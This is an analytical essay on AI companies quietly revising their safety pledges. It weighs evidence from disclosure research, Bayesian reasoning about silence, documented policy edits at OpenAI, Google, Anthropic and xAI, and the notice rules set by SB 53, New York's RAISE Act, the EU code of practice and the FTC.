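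Experiments on personal secrets seem to show the opposite. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on people who withhold information about themselves. Observers judged people harshly for choosing to withhold, mainly because they trusted them less, and even preferred people who admitted to questionable behaviour. In one experiment, according to Discover, participants acting as employers said they would rather hire a job applicant who admitted to using drugs than one who didn't answer the question. Yet people given the choice often withheld unsavoury facts about themselves, without foreseeing how badly this would look.

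The two sets of results are compatible if the effect depends on whether people can see the refusal. John told the Los Angeles Times, in *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal than to hide* (2016), that the distrust arises when someone declines to answer "a direct question". The consumers in Sah and Read's experiments had to notice for themselves that product information was missing. A silent edit is like that missing information until a reporter asks about it, and then it is more like the blank on the job application. Google had reached that second stage when Bloomberg and AFP asked about its pledge on weapons and it sent them a blog post that didn't mention the pledge.

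The studies still conflict on whether people who withhold information can predict how their audience will react. Jin and colleagues' senders predicted this well, while John and colleagues' hiders did not, perhaps because a game with clear payoffs is easier to think through than an embarrassing question. A company's communications staff have experience of both kinds of situation, so it is hard to say which result describes them better.

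### Restated accounts

Accounting offers evidence from real companies. A company that discovers it published wrong figures has to correct them, but it has some freedom over how prominently it does so. In *Stealth Disclosure of Accounting Restatements*, Files, Swanson and Tse (2009) sorted these corrections, called restatements, into three levels of prominence and measured share returns and lawsuits.

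| Where the company disclosed the restatement | Return over 3 days | Return over 20 days | Companies sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline of a press release | -8.3% | -7.9% | 27% |
| Body of a press release with another headline | -4.0% | -6.4% | 16% |
| Usually a footnote to revised figures in an earnings release | -1.5% | -3.2% | 0% |

Much of the initial advantage of a less prominent disclosure disappeared within 20 days. The gap between the headline and body groups shrank from 4.3 percentage points to 1.5, which was no longer statistically significant. The later falls occurred mainly at companies with no further news, which suggests that investors were reassessing the original press release. Most of these falls were at companies followed by at least three analysts.

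The raw figures overstate the benefit of discretion, because companies are more likely to announce serious errors in a headline. Once Files and colleagues controlled for seriousness, prominence still strongly predicted the immediate stock return, but not the return over the longer period. Lowering the prominence by one level also roughly halved the odds of a lawsuit, even after they corrected statistically for companies choosing how to disclose. Quiet disclosure seems to have delayed the damage to share prices and reduced the legal risk more lastingly.

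Even the companies in the bottom row disclosed their restatements, so their footnotes are closer to a bland changelog entry than to a silent edit. The study can't show what happened to companies that never corrected their accounts.

US regulators have tried to limit this discretion. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Chung and Cohen, 2019) explains that since 2004, companies have had to use Form 8-K to report any error that means investors should no longer rely on earlier accounts. But there is no clear guidance on which errors are that serious, which has raised concerns that companies are using less visible channels to obscure their mistakes. People who write changelogs have similar latitude in deciding which changes are too minor to list.

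How executives are paid appears to matter too. According to the American Accounting Association, Brian Hogan and Gregory Jonas analysed nearly 1,200 restatements and found that companies were more likely to disclose them quietly when top executives' pay depended more on the share price. They suggest that chief financial officers, whose pay usually depends less on the share price than a chief executive's, may do more than regulators to prevent quiet disclosure.

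### Annual reports that investors don't compare

The closest parallel to an edited policy is probably the annual report that US companies file with regulators. Much of its wording carries over from year to year, so a change can be informative. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier. It sorted the companies into five groups by how much the text had changed.

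Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, but over the following months, companies that had changed their reports the most did worse than those that had changed them the least. An investor who bought shares in the companies with the fewest changes and bet against those with the most would have earned an extra 0.34% to 0.58% a month. For changes to the section on risks, the figure was as high as 1.88%, though the researchers treat the results for individual sections as suggestive. Of all the changes, 86% made the language more negative.

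Baxter, a maker of medical products, made a subtle change of this kind. In its report for 2008, it said that "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump were possible. A year later it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't react to the new report in February 2010, but it fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around news stories that spring about tighter regulation and a recall of the pump. Cohen told Harvard Magazine (2019) that Apple had similarly warned investors about the trade war with China in its 2018 report, three or four weeks before a public announcement sent its shares down.

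About a third of reports drew explicit comparisons with phrases such as "compared to last year", and the delayed losses were concentrated among companies whose reports did not. This is the best evidence here that a changelog would help readers, though companies that make comparisons may differ in other ways. The delayed effect was also weaker, and prices reacted sooner, when more investors downloaded both the new report and the old one.

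If professional investors with money at stake overlook changed wording, ordinary chatbot users can hardly be expected to catch it. Users also have a harder task, because a deleted promise leaves nothing in the new text to find, while Baxter's warning was in the new report for anyone who read it carefully. Cohen and colleagues point out that shareholders mostly sue companies for omitting bad news, which gives companies a reason to include it in their reports. AI companies have faced much less legal pressure of this kind over their policy pages.

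### Disclosing bad news first

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for confessing to something before anyone else reveals it. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) combined six experiments with 1,573 participants, all students in Canada or Spain. Participants read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor whose poor care had harmed a patient. They learned this either from a third party or from the man himself, who in some versions also explained why he was confessing or how he had discovered the problem.

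In the main experiment, participants rated the politician's trustworthiness at an average of 3.76 out of 9 when a committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. The average rose to 5.63 when he also explained that he was confessing to avoid breaking the public's trust. Across all six experiments, confessing and explaining the confession both increased trust, but the effects were small. The paper reports a correlation of 0.13 for both effects, which can't be right because the test statistics are 6.97 and 3.61. The usual conversion gives about 0.17 for confessing and 0.09 for explaining why.

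Studies suggest that companies sometimes benefit from disclosing bad news themselves. In *Softening the blow* (2013), self-disclosure considerably reduced the impact of negative information for some companies, but for those with a good reputation it made no difference who disclosed it. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found that self-disclosure helped in crises involving moral harm, but not in those involving a harmful product. Dropping a safety promise is probably closer to the moral kind. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), self-disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. A long, polished announcement could make readers aware of that. Heidy Khlaaf, for example, read Anthropic's post about its pause commitment as a commercial signal.

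All of these experiments compare a confession with exposure by someone else, so none of them tests the outcome that makes silence attractive, in which nobody finds out. In the cost model's terms, they suggest that A is often smaller than E, but a company deciding whether to keep quiet also has to estimate p.

### How far this applies to AI companies

None of these studies is about AI companies' policies, and findings about individuals may not hold for firms. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015) discusses John's research alongside another study and concludes that sharing information can benefit individuals but hurt businesses.

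The same announcement can lose an AI company goodwill with one audience and win it business with another. When a company restates its earnings, investors learn that its reported profits were wrong, but investors in an AI company that drops a restriction may be pleased, because it can now sell to more customers or release models sooner. Some customers also need to know about the change. OpenAI wanted to work with the Pentagon, so it had no reason to hide its new policy on military use from defence officials. Silence would have helped it only with the public, its critics and perhaps some of its staff.

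Silence is less useful with staff, who often know about a change before the public does. Google's employees forced the company to write its weapons pledge, and OpenAI spent months considering how its employees would react to unrestricted lawful use by the Pentagon. An employee who learns from a news report that the company has removed a promise may resent the secrecy as well as the decision. Regulators and legislators can ask direct questions, as three senators did after Google's edit, and a company that refuses to answer risks the distrust that John and colleagues measured.

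A company also gains less from announcing a change when journalists use "quietly" for announced reversals as well as silent edits. It attracts unwelcome attention and gets little credit for honesty. Critics who want companies to announce their reversals therefore have a practical reason to reserve "quietly" for silent edits.

### Good reasons not to announce a change

Some companies keep quiet because a more prominent notice would do little good. People who receive too many notices stop reading them (notice fatigue). Annual reports give some idea of how this happens. Cohen and colleagues found that the reports grew about sixfold in length between 1995 and 2014, while the number of edits per year grew more than twelvefold. They cite research showing that investors download the average company's annual report from the regulator's website only about 28 times immediately after its release. If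 AI companies emailed every customer about every edit, most customers would probably ignore the emails, including the few that mattered.

Explaining edits also takes time. The revisions with a published account in Zhu's study averaged 49 material changes each. A company would have to write a fair explanation of every one, and lawyers would want to check the wording. *How to tell the crisis* reports that tensions between legal counsel and crisis teams are well established, and that organisations often hesitate or stay silent because they fear the legal and social consequences of what a spokesperson says. A company may also have security reasons for not explaining a change to its defences, or may worry that announcing a change of wording will lead people to believe it has changed its conduct.

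These are better reasons for not sending an email or writing a blog post than for leaving a change out of a changelog. People who don't care about a changelog never have to open it. A redline takes even less work, since software can produce one in seconds and nobody has to decide which changes matter or how to justify them. Companies that worry about fatigue could publish a redline of every revision and email users only about the changes that affect them most.

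## What does failure to acknowledge a pledge reveal about motive?

Companies sometimes have respectable reasons for not announcing a change, so they aren't always trying to hide it. A company's motive for changing a pledge can also differ from its motive for not mentioning the change, although critics often suspect that a company that drops a pledge without acknowledging it had no good reason for dropping it.

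A company may hide a change it made for a sensible reason or announce one it made for a self-serving reason, so its openness doesn't reliably show its motive. Suppose a company cancels its yearly safety drill because the drill teaches staff nothing. It boasted about the drill last year, so it leaves the cancellation out of its changelog to avoid embarrassment. Another company stops hiring outside auditors because they delay its launches, and says so in a blog post.

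### Silence as a likelihood ratio

Belief change or rationalisation could explain a dropped pledge. In the first case, people at the company dropped the pledge because they came to think it was mistaken. In the second, they dropped it because it had become inconvenient, and found respectable reasons afterwards.

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, apply it to silence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a dropped pledge, the rule is:

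odds of rationalisation after the silence = odds before × P(silence if rationalisation) ÷ P(silence if belief change)

The silence is evidence of rationalisation if the ratio is above 1, and is no evidence about motive if the ratio is exactly 1. The table gives three examples with invented probabilities, each starting from even odds.

| What outsiders observe | Probability under rationalisation | Probability under belief change | Ratio | Chance of rationalisation |
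|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice of the change | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 60% |
| A changelog that lists other changes but omits this one | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| No notice, where nearly all edits are silent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |

In the last row, silence is very common, but almost as common among sincere companies as insincere ones, so observing it barely changes the likelihood that a company is insincere. xAI is a real example. It never explained its revisions, which by Zhu's count included 23 strengthenings and 22 new commitments as well as 43 weakenings, so its silence about any one change doesn't show why it made that change.

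The ratio of 6 depends heavily on the 0.05 chance that a sincere company would leave the change out. At 0.15, the ratio would be 2 and the result 67%. In Zhu's data, companies that published an account left out 30% of their strengthenings, which they had no obvious reason to hide, so innocent omissions seem common. If sincere companies omit changes at that rate, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.30, or about 3.3, even if every insincere company omits the change. From even odds, the chance of rationalisation then can't exceed 77%. A ratio of 6 is therefore plausible only for a change that a sincere company would almost certainly have listed.

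Readers also have to choose their starting odds. With a likelihood ratio of 6, someone who initially gives rationalisation a 20% chance ends up at 60%, while someone who starts at 50% ends up at 86%. A critic and an admirer of the company could therefore agree on the ratio and still disagree about the motive.

Readers also cannot simply multiply the ratios for several omissions from one changelog. OpenAI left ten material changes to its Preparedness Framework unmentioned, and multiplying ten ratios of 6 would give absurd odds of about sixty million to one. The same people probably wrote the whole list with one idea of what was worth including, so the ten omissions may reflect a single decision.

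### The argument from silence

Historians have long argued about when an author's silence is evidence. In an argument from silence, a historian concludes that something didn't happen because an author who would have mentioned it did not. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018) explains how the philosopher Timothy McGrew broke the problem into three questions in 2014. If the event happened, would the author have noticed it? If so, would the author have recorded it? Would that record have survived?

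Multiplying the three probabilities estimates how likely historians would be to have a record if the event had happened. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.73, and finding no record raises the chance that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, the product is only about 0.30, and the chance stays below 60%. The strength of silence as evidence depends on how likely the author was to speak, so it can be weak even when each of the three steps is fairly likely.

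This method needs a few adjustments for policy edits. Archived copies already show that the company dropped the pledge, so the open question is whether it deliberately avoided saying so, and the missing record is an acknowledgement. McGrew's questions become whether the person who wrote the announcement knew about the change, whether that person would have mentioned it if the company had nothing to hide, and whether outsiders would have found the notice. The table works through two invented cases, assuming that a company trying to conceal a change leaves readers without an acknowledgement 95% of the time.

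| | Famous pledge | Obscure footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the writer knew of the change | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Chance that an open writer would mention it | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Chance that outsiders would find the notice | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that an open company leaves no acknowledgement to be found | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood ratio for concealment | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Chance of concealment, from even odds | 80% | 54% |

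Nobody has measured these probabilities. John Lange, who wrote about the problem in 1966, thought they might be impossible to determine and that historians had to rely on "their hunches". The calculation is still useful because a critic using it has to state which step makes the silence suspicious. For example, a critic who thinks the footnote case is damning has to explain why an open writer would probably have mentioned the footnote.

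Milstead's main example also shows a risk for people who study policy edits. The Victorian writer Walter Cassels argued that Papias, an early bishop, didn't know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never reported that Papias had mentioned them. This argument depends on the silence of both Papias and Eusebius, so it needs six probabilities instead of three. If each is 0.95, the probability that Cassels's conclusion is true still rises from 50% to 79%, but if each is 0.6, it barely moves from 50%.

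Someone who concludes from a lack of news reports that a company sent no notice is making the same kind of argument. The company might have emailed its customers without any reporter seeing the email or thinking it worth a story.

### What makes an acknowledgement more likely

A prominent pledge most directly raises the expectation that a company will acknowledge changing it. The people revising a policy will know its best-known promise and expect readers to wonder what happened to it. But prominence depends partly on who is reading. The website History of Philosophy warns students against assuming that a philosopher left something out on purpose, since what readers expect an author to mention depends largely on the readers' own interests. Steven Adler had praised OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models before the company narrowed that promise, so he was more likely than most to expect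 a changelog entry. OpenAI's staff may not have seen the promise as one of the framework's main features.

An omission is also more telling when the changelog lists smaller changes, because its author had a place to mention the larger one and evidently didn't reserve the list for major news. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, reports that one of Lange's conditions for a conclusive argument from silence is that the author meant to list everything of the kind in question. Few changelogs meet that condition. OpenAI claimed to list only key changes, so a missing minor change is unsurprising, but the omission of a change more important than those listed is harder to explain.

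Once a reporter has asked a company whether it dropped a pledge, the company can't be silent merely because it didn't think to mention the change. Young and colleagues tested how people interpret an unanswered question. They had 325 British participants read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of the government's tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member who didn't work in the finance department. The question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street.

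Participants took the silence as evidence against whatever the politician would have liked to say. They drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was likely to know the answer and when lying would have had worse consequences. Young and colleagues also asked a separate group of 49 people about their assumptions, such as how biased the politician was, and used the answers to predict the main group's judgements. These predictions explained about 98% of the variation in the average judgements across the eight dialogues. The experiment shows how people reason about silence, but not how often silent politicians are hiding bad news.

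A press officer at an AI company can easily find out whether a sentence is still on a page, but may not know why the policy team removed it. An unanswered question about the text is therefore better evidence of evasion than an unanswered question about motive.

A company's explanation may also shift after someone discovers the change. A company that gave a complete explanation has no need for another, so a shift makes it more likely that the company first offered a convenient reason and then found that reporters weren't satisfied. But a press officer may simply have answered quickly from a prepared statement before talking to the people who made the decision. The second explanation helps to tell these cases apart. Added detail is consistent with a hurried first answer, while an interest the first explanation left out, such as a new customer, suggests that someone preferred not to mention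 it.

### From concealment to the reason for the change

Even strong evidence of concealment supports only a weak conclusion about why a company changed its pledge. In the example of the famous pledge, silence made concealment 80% likely. Suppose that companies conceal 70% of the changes they have rationalised and 30% of those that reflect a real change of belief. Some companies in both groups will also leave a change unacknowledged by accident, as open companies do 23% of the time in that example. The probabilities of silence are then:

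- **Under rationalisation:** 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.23, or about 0.73.
- **Under belief change:** 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.23, or about 0.45.

The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the chance of rationalisation rises from 50% to only 62%. Silence makes concealment probable, but it leaves the reason for the change almost as uncertain as before, because sincere companies can also stay silent out of embarrassment, fear of critics or a dislike of bad headlines.

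### Rival explanations

Routine redrafting is the most common innocent explanation. People who rewrite a whole document focus on its new structure and may not notice that they have dropped a phrase from the old version. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current safety frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. Staff who see a framework as a working document might not think about outside readers. If redrafting is the cause, the omissions should include good news as well as bad, and the company should readily supply the missing information when asked.

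A company may also stay silent out of legal caution. A lawyer might advise that calling an edit a "dropped pledge" would concede that the old text was a promise, or that an opponent could quote the explanation in court. The company would then stay silent mainly about unfavourable changes, and would continue to say little when asked. A company hiding the change for worse reasons would behave the same way. Legal caution is therefore one motive for deliberate silence, and it implies nothing discreditable about the change itself.

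Employees may also stay silent out of caution. In *Silence and Objecting*, Lackey (2018) argues that the main philosophical account of silence and the duty to object describes ideal conditions and leaves out real ones, especially those marginalised people face. A large company with a press office can hardly claim it had no opportunity to speak, but a junior employee who disagrees with a decision may be unable to object safely. The absence of complaints from staff therefore doesn't show that they accepted the company's reasons.

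Poor coordination between teams can also produce an incomplete account. Zhu compares two ideas from sociology. The first is structural secrecy, Diane Vaughan's explanation of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, no team can see everything the others are doing. The people who write a changelog record the changes they intended and miss those they didn't notice. This would leave gaps, but the gaps wouldn't favour the company.

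The other idea is decoupling, in which an organisation's formal structure differs from what it does. Decoupling would make unfavourable changes less visible. Zhu thinks it fits better because companies were less clear when they weakened their policies than when they strengthened them. Zhu still declines to infer intent, since changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about new measures. Zhu says the study's main risk is that readers will mistake silence for concealment.

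Companies failed to mention weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, as structural secrecy predicts. But when they did mention a change, notices of weakenings were about 1.7 times as likely as notices of strengthenings to omit the direction of the change. Vague wording is therefore a better warning sign of a weakening than a missing entry is, though it does not indicate bad motives.

A company may also still honour a pledge that it no longer lists. Zhu found that companies that published accounts of their revisions had moved eight commitments to another document or to a list of recommendations, but had clearly announced only two of the moves. One of the eight involved Anthropic's plans for auditing its security, which version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy left out. Zhu traced the plans to a separate compliance document, but Anthropic never connects that document to them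 in its account of the revision.

In the old policy text, Anthropic expected periodic tests by expert attackers "who are industry-renowned". The compliance document is less specific, saying that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic had not abandoned the audits, though someone who read only the policy would conclude that it had.

Redrafting and poor coordination explain a company's silence about a change much better before anyone asks about it than afterwards. A company that forgot to mention the change can add a changelog entry the next day. If it still hasn't done so after months of press coverage, somebody has probably decided against it.

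### How the cases compare

The table ranks the documented cases by the strength of the evidence that the company avoided acknowledging the change. The last column separately covers why the company made the change.

| Change | Evidence of deliberate silence | Evidence about the reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons | Strong | Hints only |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | Strong | Good, from OpenAI's own statements |
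| OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models | Moderate | Little |
| Google DeepMind's numerical threshold | Weak to moderate | None |
| OpenAI's offer to show its governing documents | Weak | Little |
| Anthropic's revised pause wording in 2024 | Weak | None |
| Footnote 6 of OpenAI's framework | Weak | None |
| "Safely" in OpenAI's mission | Very weak | None |
| xAI's framework revisions | None for any particular change | None |
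| The White House entry on Anthropic's hub | None | Suggests a listing error |

Google's pledge on weapons was famous, and the company avoided direct questions about removing it. Redrafting and poor coordination can't explain that, although legal caution might. Google's remarks about democracies and national security could reflect a sincere change of view about defence work, a wish for contracts, or both.

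OpenAI's revision of its ban on military use meets nearly every condition for expecting an acknowledgement. The ban was well known, the revision had a changelog entry, a spokesperson avoided The Intercept's question about the scope of the new rule, and the company's explanation then shifted. This case ranks just below Google's because OpenAI did acknowledge the old ban within a week, though never in its changelog. OpenAI's statements are better evidence about the reason for the change than its silence. They show that it wanted to do defence work, but it could also have sincerely believed that such work was beneficial.

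OpenAI's changelog should have mentioned that the company had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models, but it didn't. OpenAI also left out a change Zhu found, which replaced a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause on third-party testing. Adler suspected that OpenAI hadn't been running the fine-tuned tests. If so, embarrassment would explain its silence, and the silence wouldn't show that it had a bad reason for narrowing the promise.

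Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions, which would lead readers to expect more precise thresholds, but one threshold lost its number. The company was describing a group of definitions, though, and others may have become more precise.

When WIRED asked, OpenAI confirmed that it had withdrawn its offer to show people its governing documents. This confirmation is some evidence against concealment. OpenAI's appeal to industry standards explains why it could withdraw the offer, but not why it wanted to.

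Anthropic's 2024 changelog didn't mention that the company had softened its pause pledge. But when Anthropic announced the same revision, it volunteered that it had broken some of its own rules, which a company intent on hiding bad news would be unlikely to do. People can also reasonably disagree about whether the new wording was weaker.

Footnote 6 replaced no explicit rule and looks like a technical note, so even a candid author might not have mentioned it. Few people would expect an organisation to announce that it had reworded its mission statement on a tax form, and OpenAI's new wording matched its Charter. A reader could ask why xAI never explains its revisions, but the answer wouldn't be specific to any one change.

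The missing entry on Anthropic's hub is the only case in which later events suggest that the company had not abandoned its pledge. Anthropic publicly confirmed the White House commitments and then restored the entry, which it probably would not have done if it had abandoned them.

### What an announcement proves

The table omits Anthropic's decision to give up its pause commitment because the company acknowledged it. That acknowledgement is good evidence that Anthropic was candid about the change, but it doesn't show that the reasons Anthropic gave were its real ones.

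If silence has a probability of 0.6 under rationalisation and 0.4 under belief change, an announcement has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so it lowers the chance of rationalisation from 50% to 40%. In the changelog example, leaving out the weakening raised that chance to 86%, while listing it, which has probabilities of 0.70 and 0.95, lowers the chance only to 42%. An incomplete changelog can therefore damage a company's credibility far more than a complete one can improve it.

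Young and colleagues' model suggests why readers should trust a company's admission that it dropped a pledge more than the reasons it gives. In the model, a strongly biased source that wants people to believe something untrue stays silent if lying would harm it and lies otherwise. A company would rather not make such an admission, and anyone with an archived copy of the pledge could disprove a denial, so the admission is credible. The company's account of its motives is flattering and very hard to disprove, so the company could give the same account whether or not it was true.

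A company can also be candid about a change in one document and less candid in the next. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes the February 2026 revision as an update "to reflect our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk", without mentioning the pause commitment. Someone who read only the hub would learn less about that change than someone who read Anthropic's original post.

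What people argued before the change and what the company does after it are better evidence of sincerity. Holden Karnofsky had pushed for Anthropic's revision for about a year, which makes it less likely that the company invented its reasons at the last minute. Anthropic argues that pausing is pointless because rivals would carry on. By that reasoning, a pause should be worthwhile when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and Anthropic promises in the policy to delay in that situation unless it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. If that situation arises, outsiders could check whether Anthropic delays at real commercial cost, which would support its stated reason, or finds grounds not to, which would count heavily against it.

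## When must a company announce a change to its commitments?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a comparable rule for companies that sign its code of practice. US consumer protection law also limits how companies can change their terms for users. These rules mostly don't cover principles pages, mission statements and commitment lists.

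### State laws on safety frameworks

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each "large frontier developer" to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on how it manages catastrophic risk. If a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The law puts its main duties on these large developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

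Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A company can incur it by failing to publish a required document, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording on notice but sets higher penalties for repeat violations. The governor signed the amended act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, companies don't have to publish a framework there until 2028.

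| Rule | Applies from | What a company must provide after a change | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The new framework and a justification, in public | 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 for frameworks | The same | 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
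| EU code of practice | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | The new framework with a changelog, to the EU's AI Office | Five business days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

None of the three states defines a material modification or requires a list of changes, a copy of the old text or a statement of whether each change makes the framework stricter or looser. A company could therefore justify a rewrite in general terms and leave out a weakening it considers immaterial. For example, OpenAI might have called footnote 6 in its Preparedness Framework immaterial. A justification for a particular change should presumably identify that change, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

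The deadline also lets a company make a change before explaining it. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. If a company made a similar change to its legal framework today, with the same timing, it could wait until 22 days after the launch to publish its reasons.

The ban on misleading statements may matter more than the duty to give notice. It covers what a company says anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company seriously weakened a commitment and described the change in its changelog as a clarification, the attorney general could argue that the company broke the law by describing it that way.

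Illinois adds an outside check through its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will see unredacted documents and report any material departure from the act's framework requirements, including the duty to justify changes. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could therefore notice an unexplained edit that no one else outside the company had spotted.

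### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a company can show that it meets those duties by following the code of practice. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the AI Office frameworks that meet set criteria. The code's rule on updates is more specific than the American rules. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update.

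The public may see much less than the AI Office does. The code asks companies to publish only a summarised version of the framework and its updates, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A signatory could comply fully without ever showing its changelog to the public. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

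### Consumer protection law

In February 2024, the Federal Trade Commission warned companies against quiet, retroactive changes to their terms. The warning drew on earlier cases rather than creating a new rule. One of those cases was against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme.

Gateway had promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. According to the FTC's 2004 complaint, it began renting the information to marketers in April 2003, including the age ranges and genders of customers' children. That June it rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it already held.

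The FTC made three separate allegations:

- **A broken promise:** Gateway deceived customers by renting out their information while its policy said it would not.
- **A retroactive change:** it treated them unfairly by applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one.
- **Missing notice:** it deceived them again by not telling them about the change, because it had promised to do so.

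Gateway settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing to get customers' consent before applying such a change to information it had already collected.

Under the FTC's general test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A pledge can meet this test if the company breaks it while still displaying it. Deleting the pledge is usually safer, because the company stops making the claim. The deletion can still cause legal trouble if the company applies the change to data collected or purchases made under the old promise, if it had promised to announce changes, or if it still implies elsewhere that the pledge stands.

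Materiality would be hard to prove for many AI pledges. A promise about how a company uses people's chats plainly affects whether they use its product, but it would be harder to prove that many people chose Google's search engine because Google had promised not to build weapons. A pause commitment falls in between, since some businesses may have picked Anthropic for its reputation on safety. OpenAI's aim to benefit "all of humanity" is probably too vague for anyone to prove that it misled a customer.

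### Which known changes would need notice today?

The table applies the current rules, including those due to take effect by 2028, to changes that companies have already made. Several of the changes predate the rules.

| Change | Type of document | Would the company have to announce it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its ban on military use | Usage policy | No |
| Google drops its pledge on weapons | Principles page | No |
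| The White House entry disappears from Anthropic's hub | Commitment list | No |
| OpenAI removes "safely" from its mission | Mission statement | No |
| OpenAI narrows its promise to test fine-tuned models | Safety framework | Yes, if the change is material |
| Anthropic gives up its pause commitment | Voluntary safety policy | Probably not |
| LinkedIn trains AI on members' data before updating its terms | Consumer terms | Possibly, under consumer protection law |

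SB 53 does apply to usage policies in one respect. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions" on them. These reports will be dated records of the rules for customers, so if a company drops a restriction between two releases, anyone who compares the reports should be able to see the change. The company doesn't have to point it out.

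SB 53 covers military work even less. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most other subjects. It covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company could drop all its promises about bias, elections or children's safety without having to justify the change under the law.

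### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's pause commitment is the most surprising "probably not" in the table, because it was the central promise of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the industry's best-known safety framework. The answer is "probably not" because Anthropic uses a different document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. When it published that framework on 19 December 2025, it became the first major AI company to describe how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The Responsible Scaling Policy remained in place but voluntary.

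Anthropic said the voluntary policy would reflect what it thought best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". This is a reasonable purpose for a second document, because a company will be less willing to try ideas that might fail if each failure could lead to a penalty.

The Midas Project sees the arrangement as a way to avoid binding promises. Writing for the group, Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it defines tiers of risk without binding safeguards for them. In Gallagher's view, the law can now enforce only Anthropic's vague commitments, not its detailed ones.

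SB 53 allows a company to publish a framework with little in it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and simply requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's compliance framework does contain substantive statements, however, and the company could face a penalty if, for example, its statement about independent security reviews were untrue.

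The compliance framework also covers some dangers that the voluntary policy no longer covers. According to Anthropic's hub, the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework adds hacking, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not list manipulation among the risks when it announced the framework in December 2025. It may have added manipulation later to satisfy the EU code, which treats it as a systemic risk.

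Two months after praising SB 53 for preventing quiet retreats, Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in a document that, by the company's own account, the law doesn't govern. It did so openly and explained the change at much greater length than SB 53 would have required. But another company could likewise keep an ambitious promise out of the framework that SB 53 requires, then drop that promise without announcing it.

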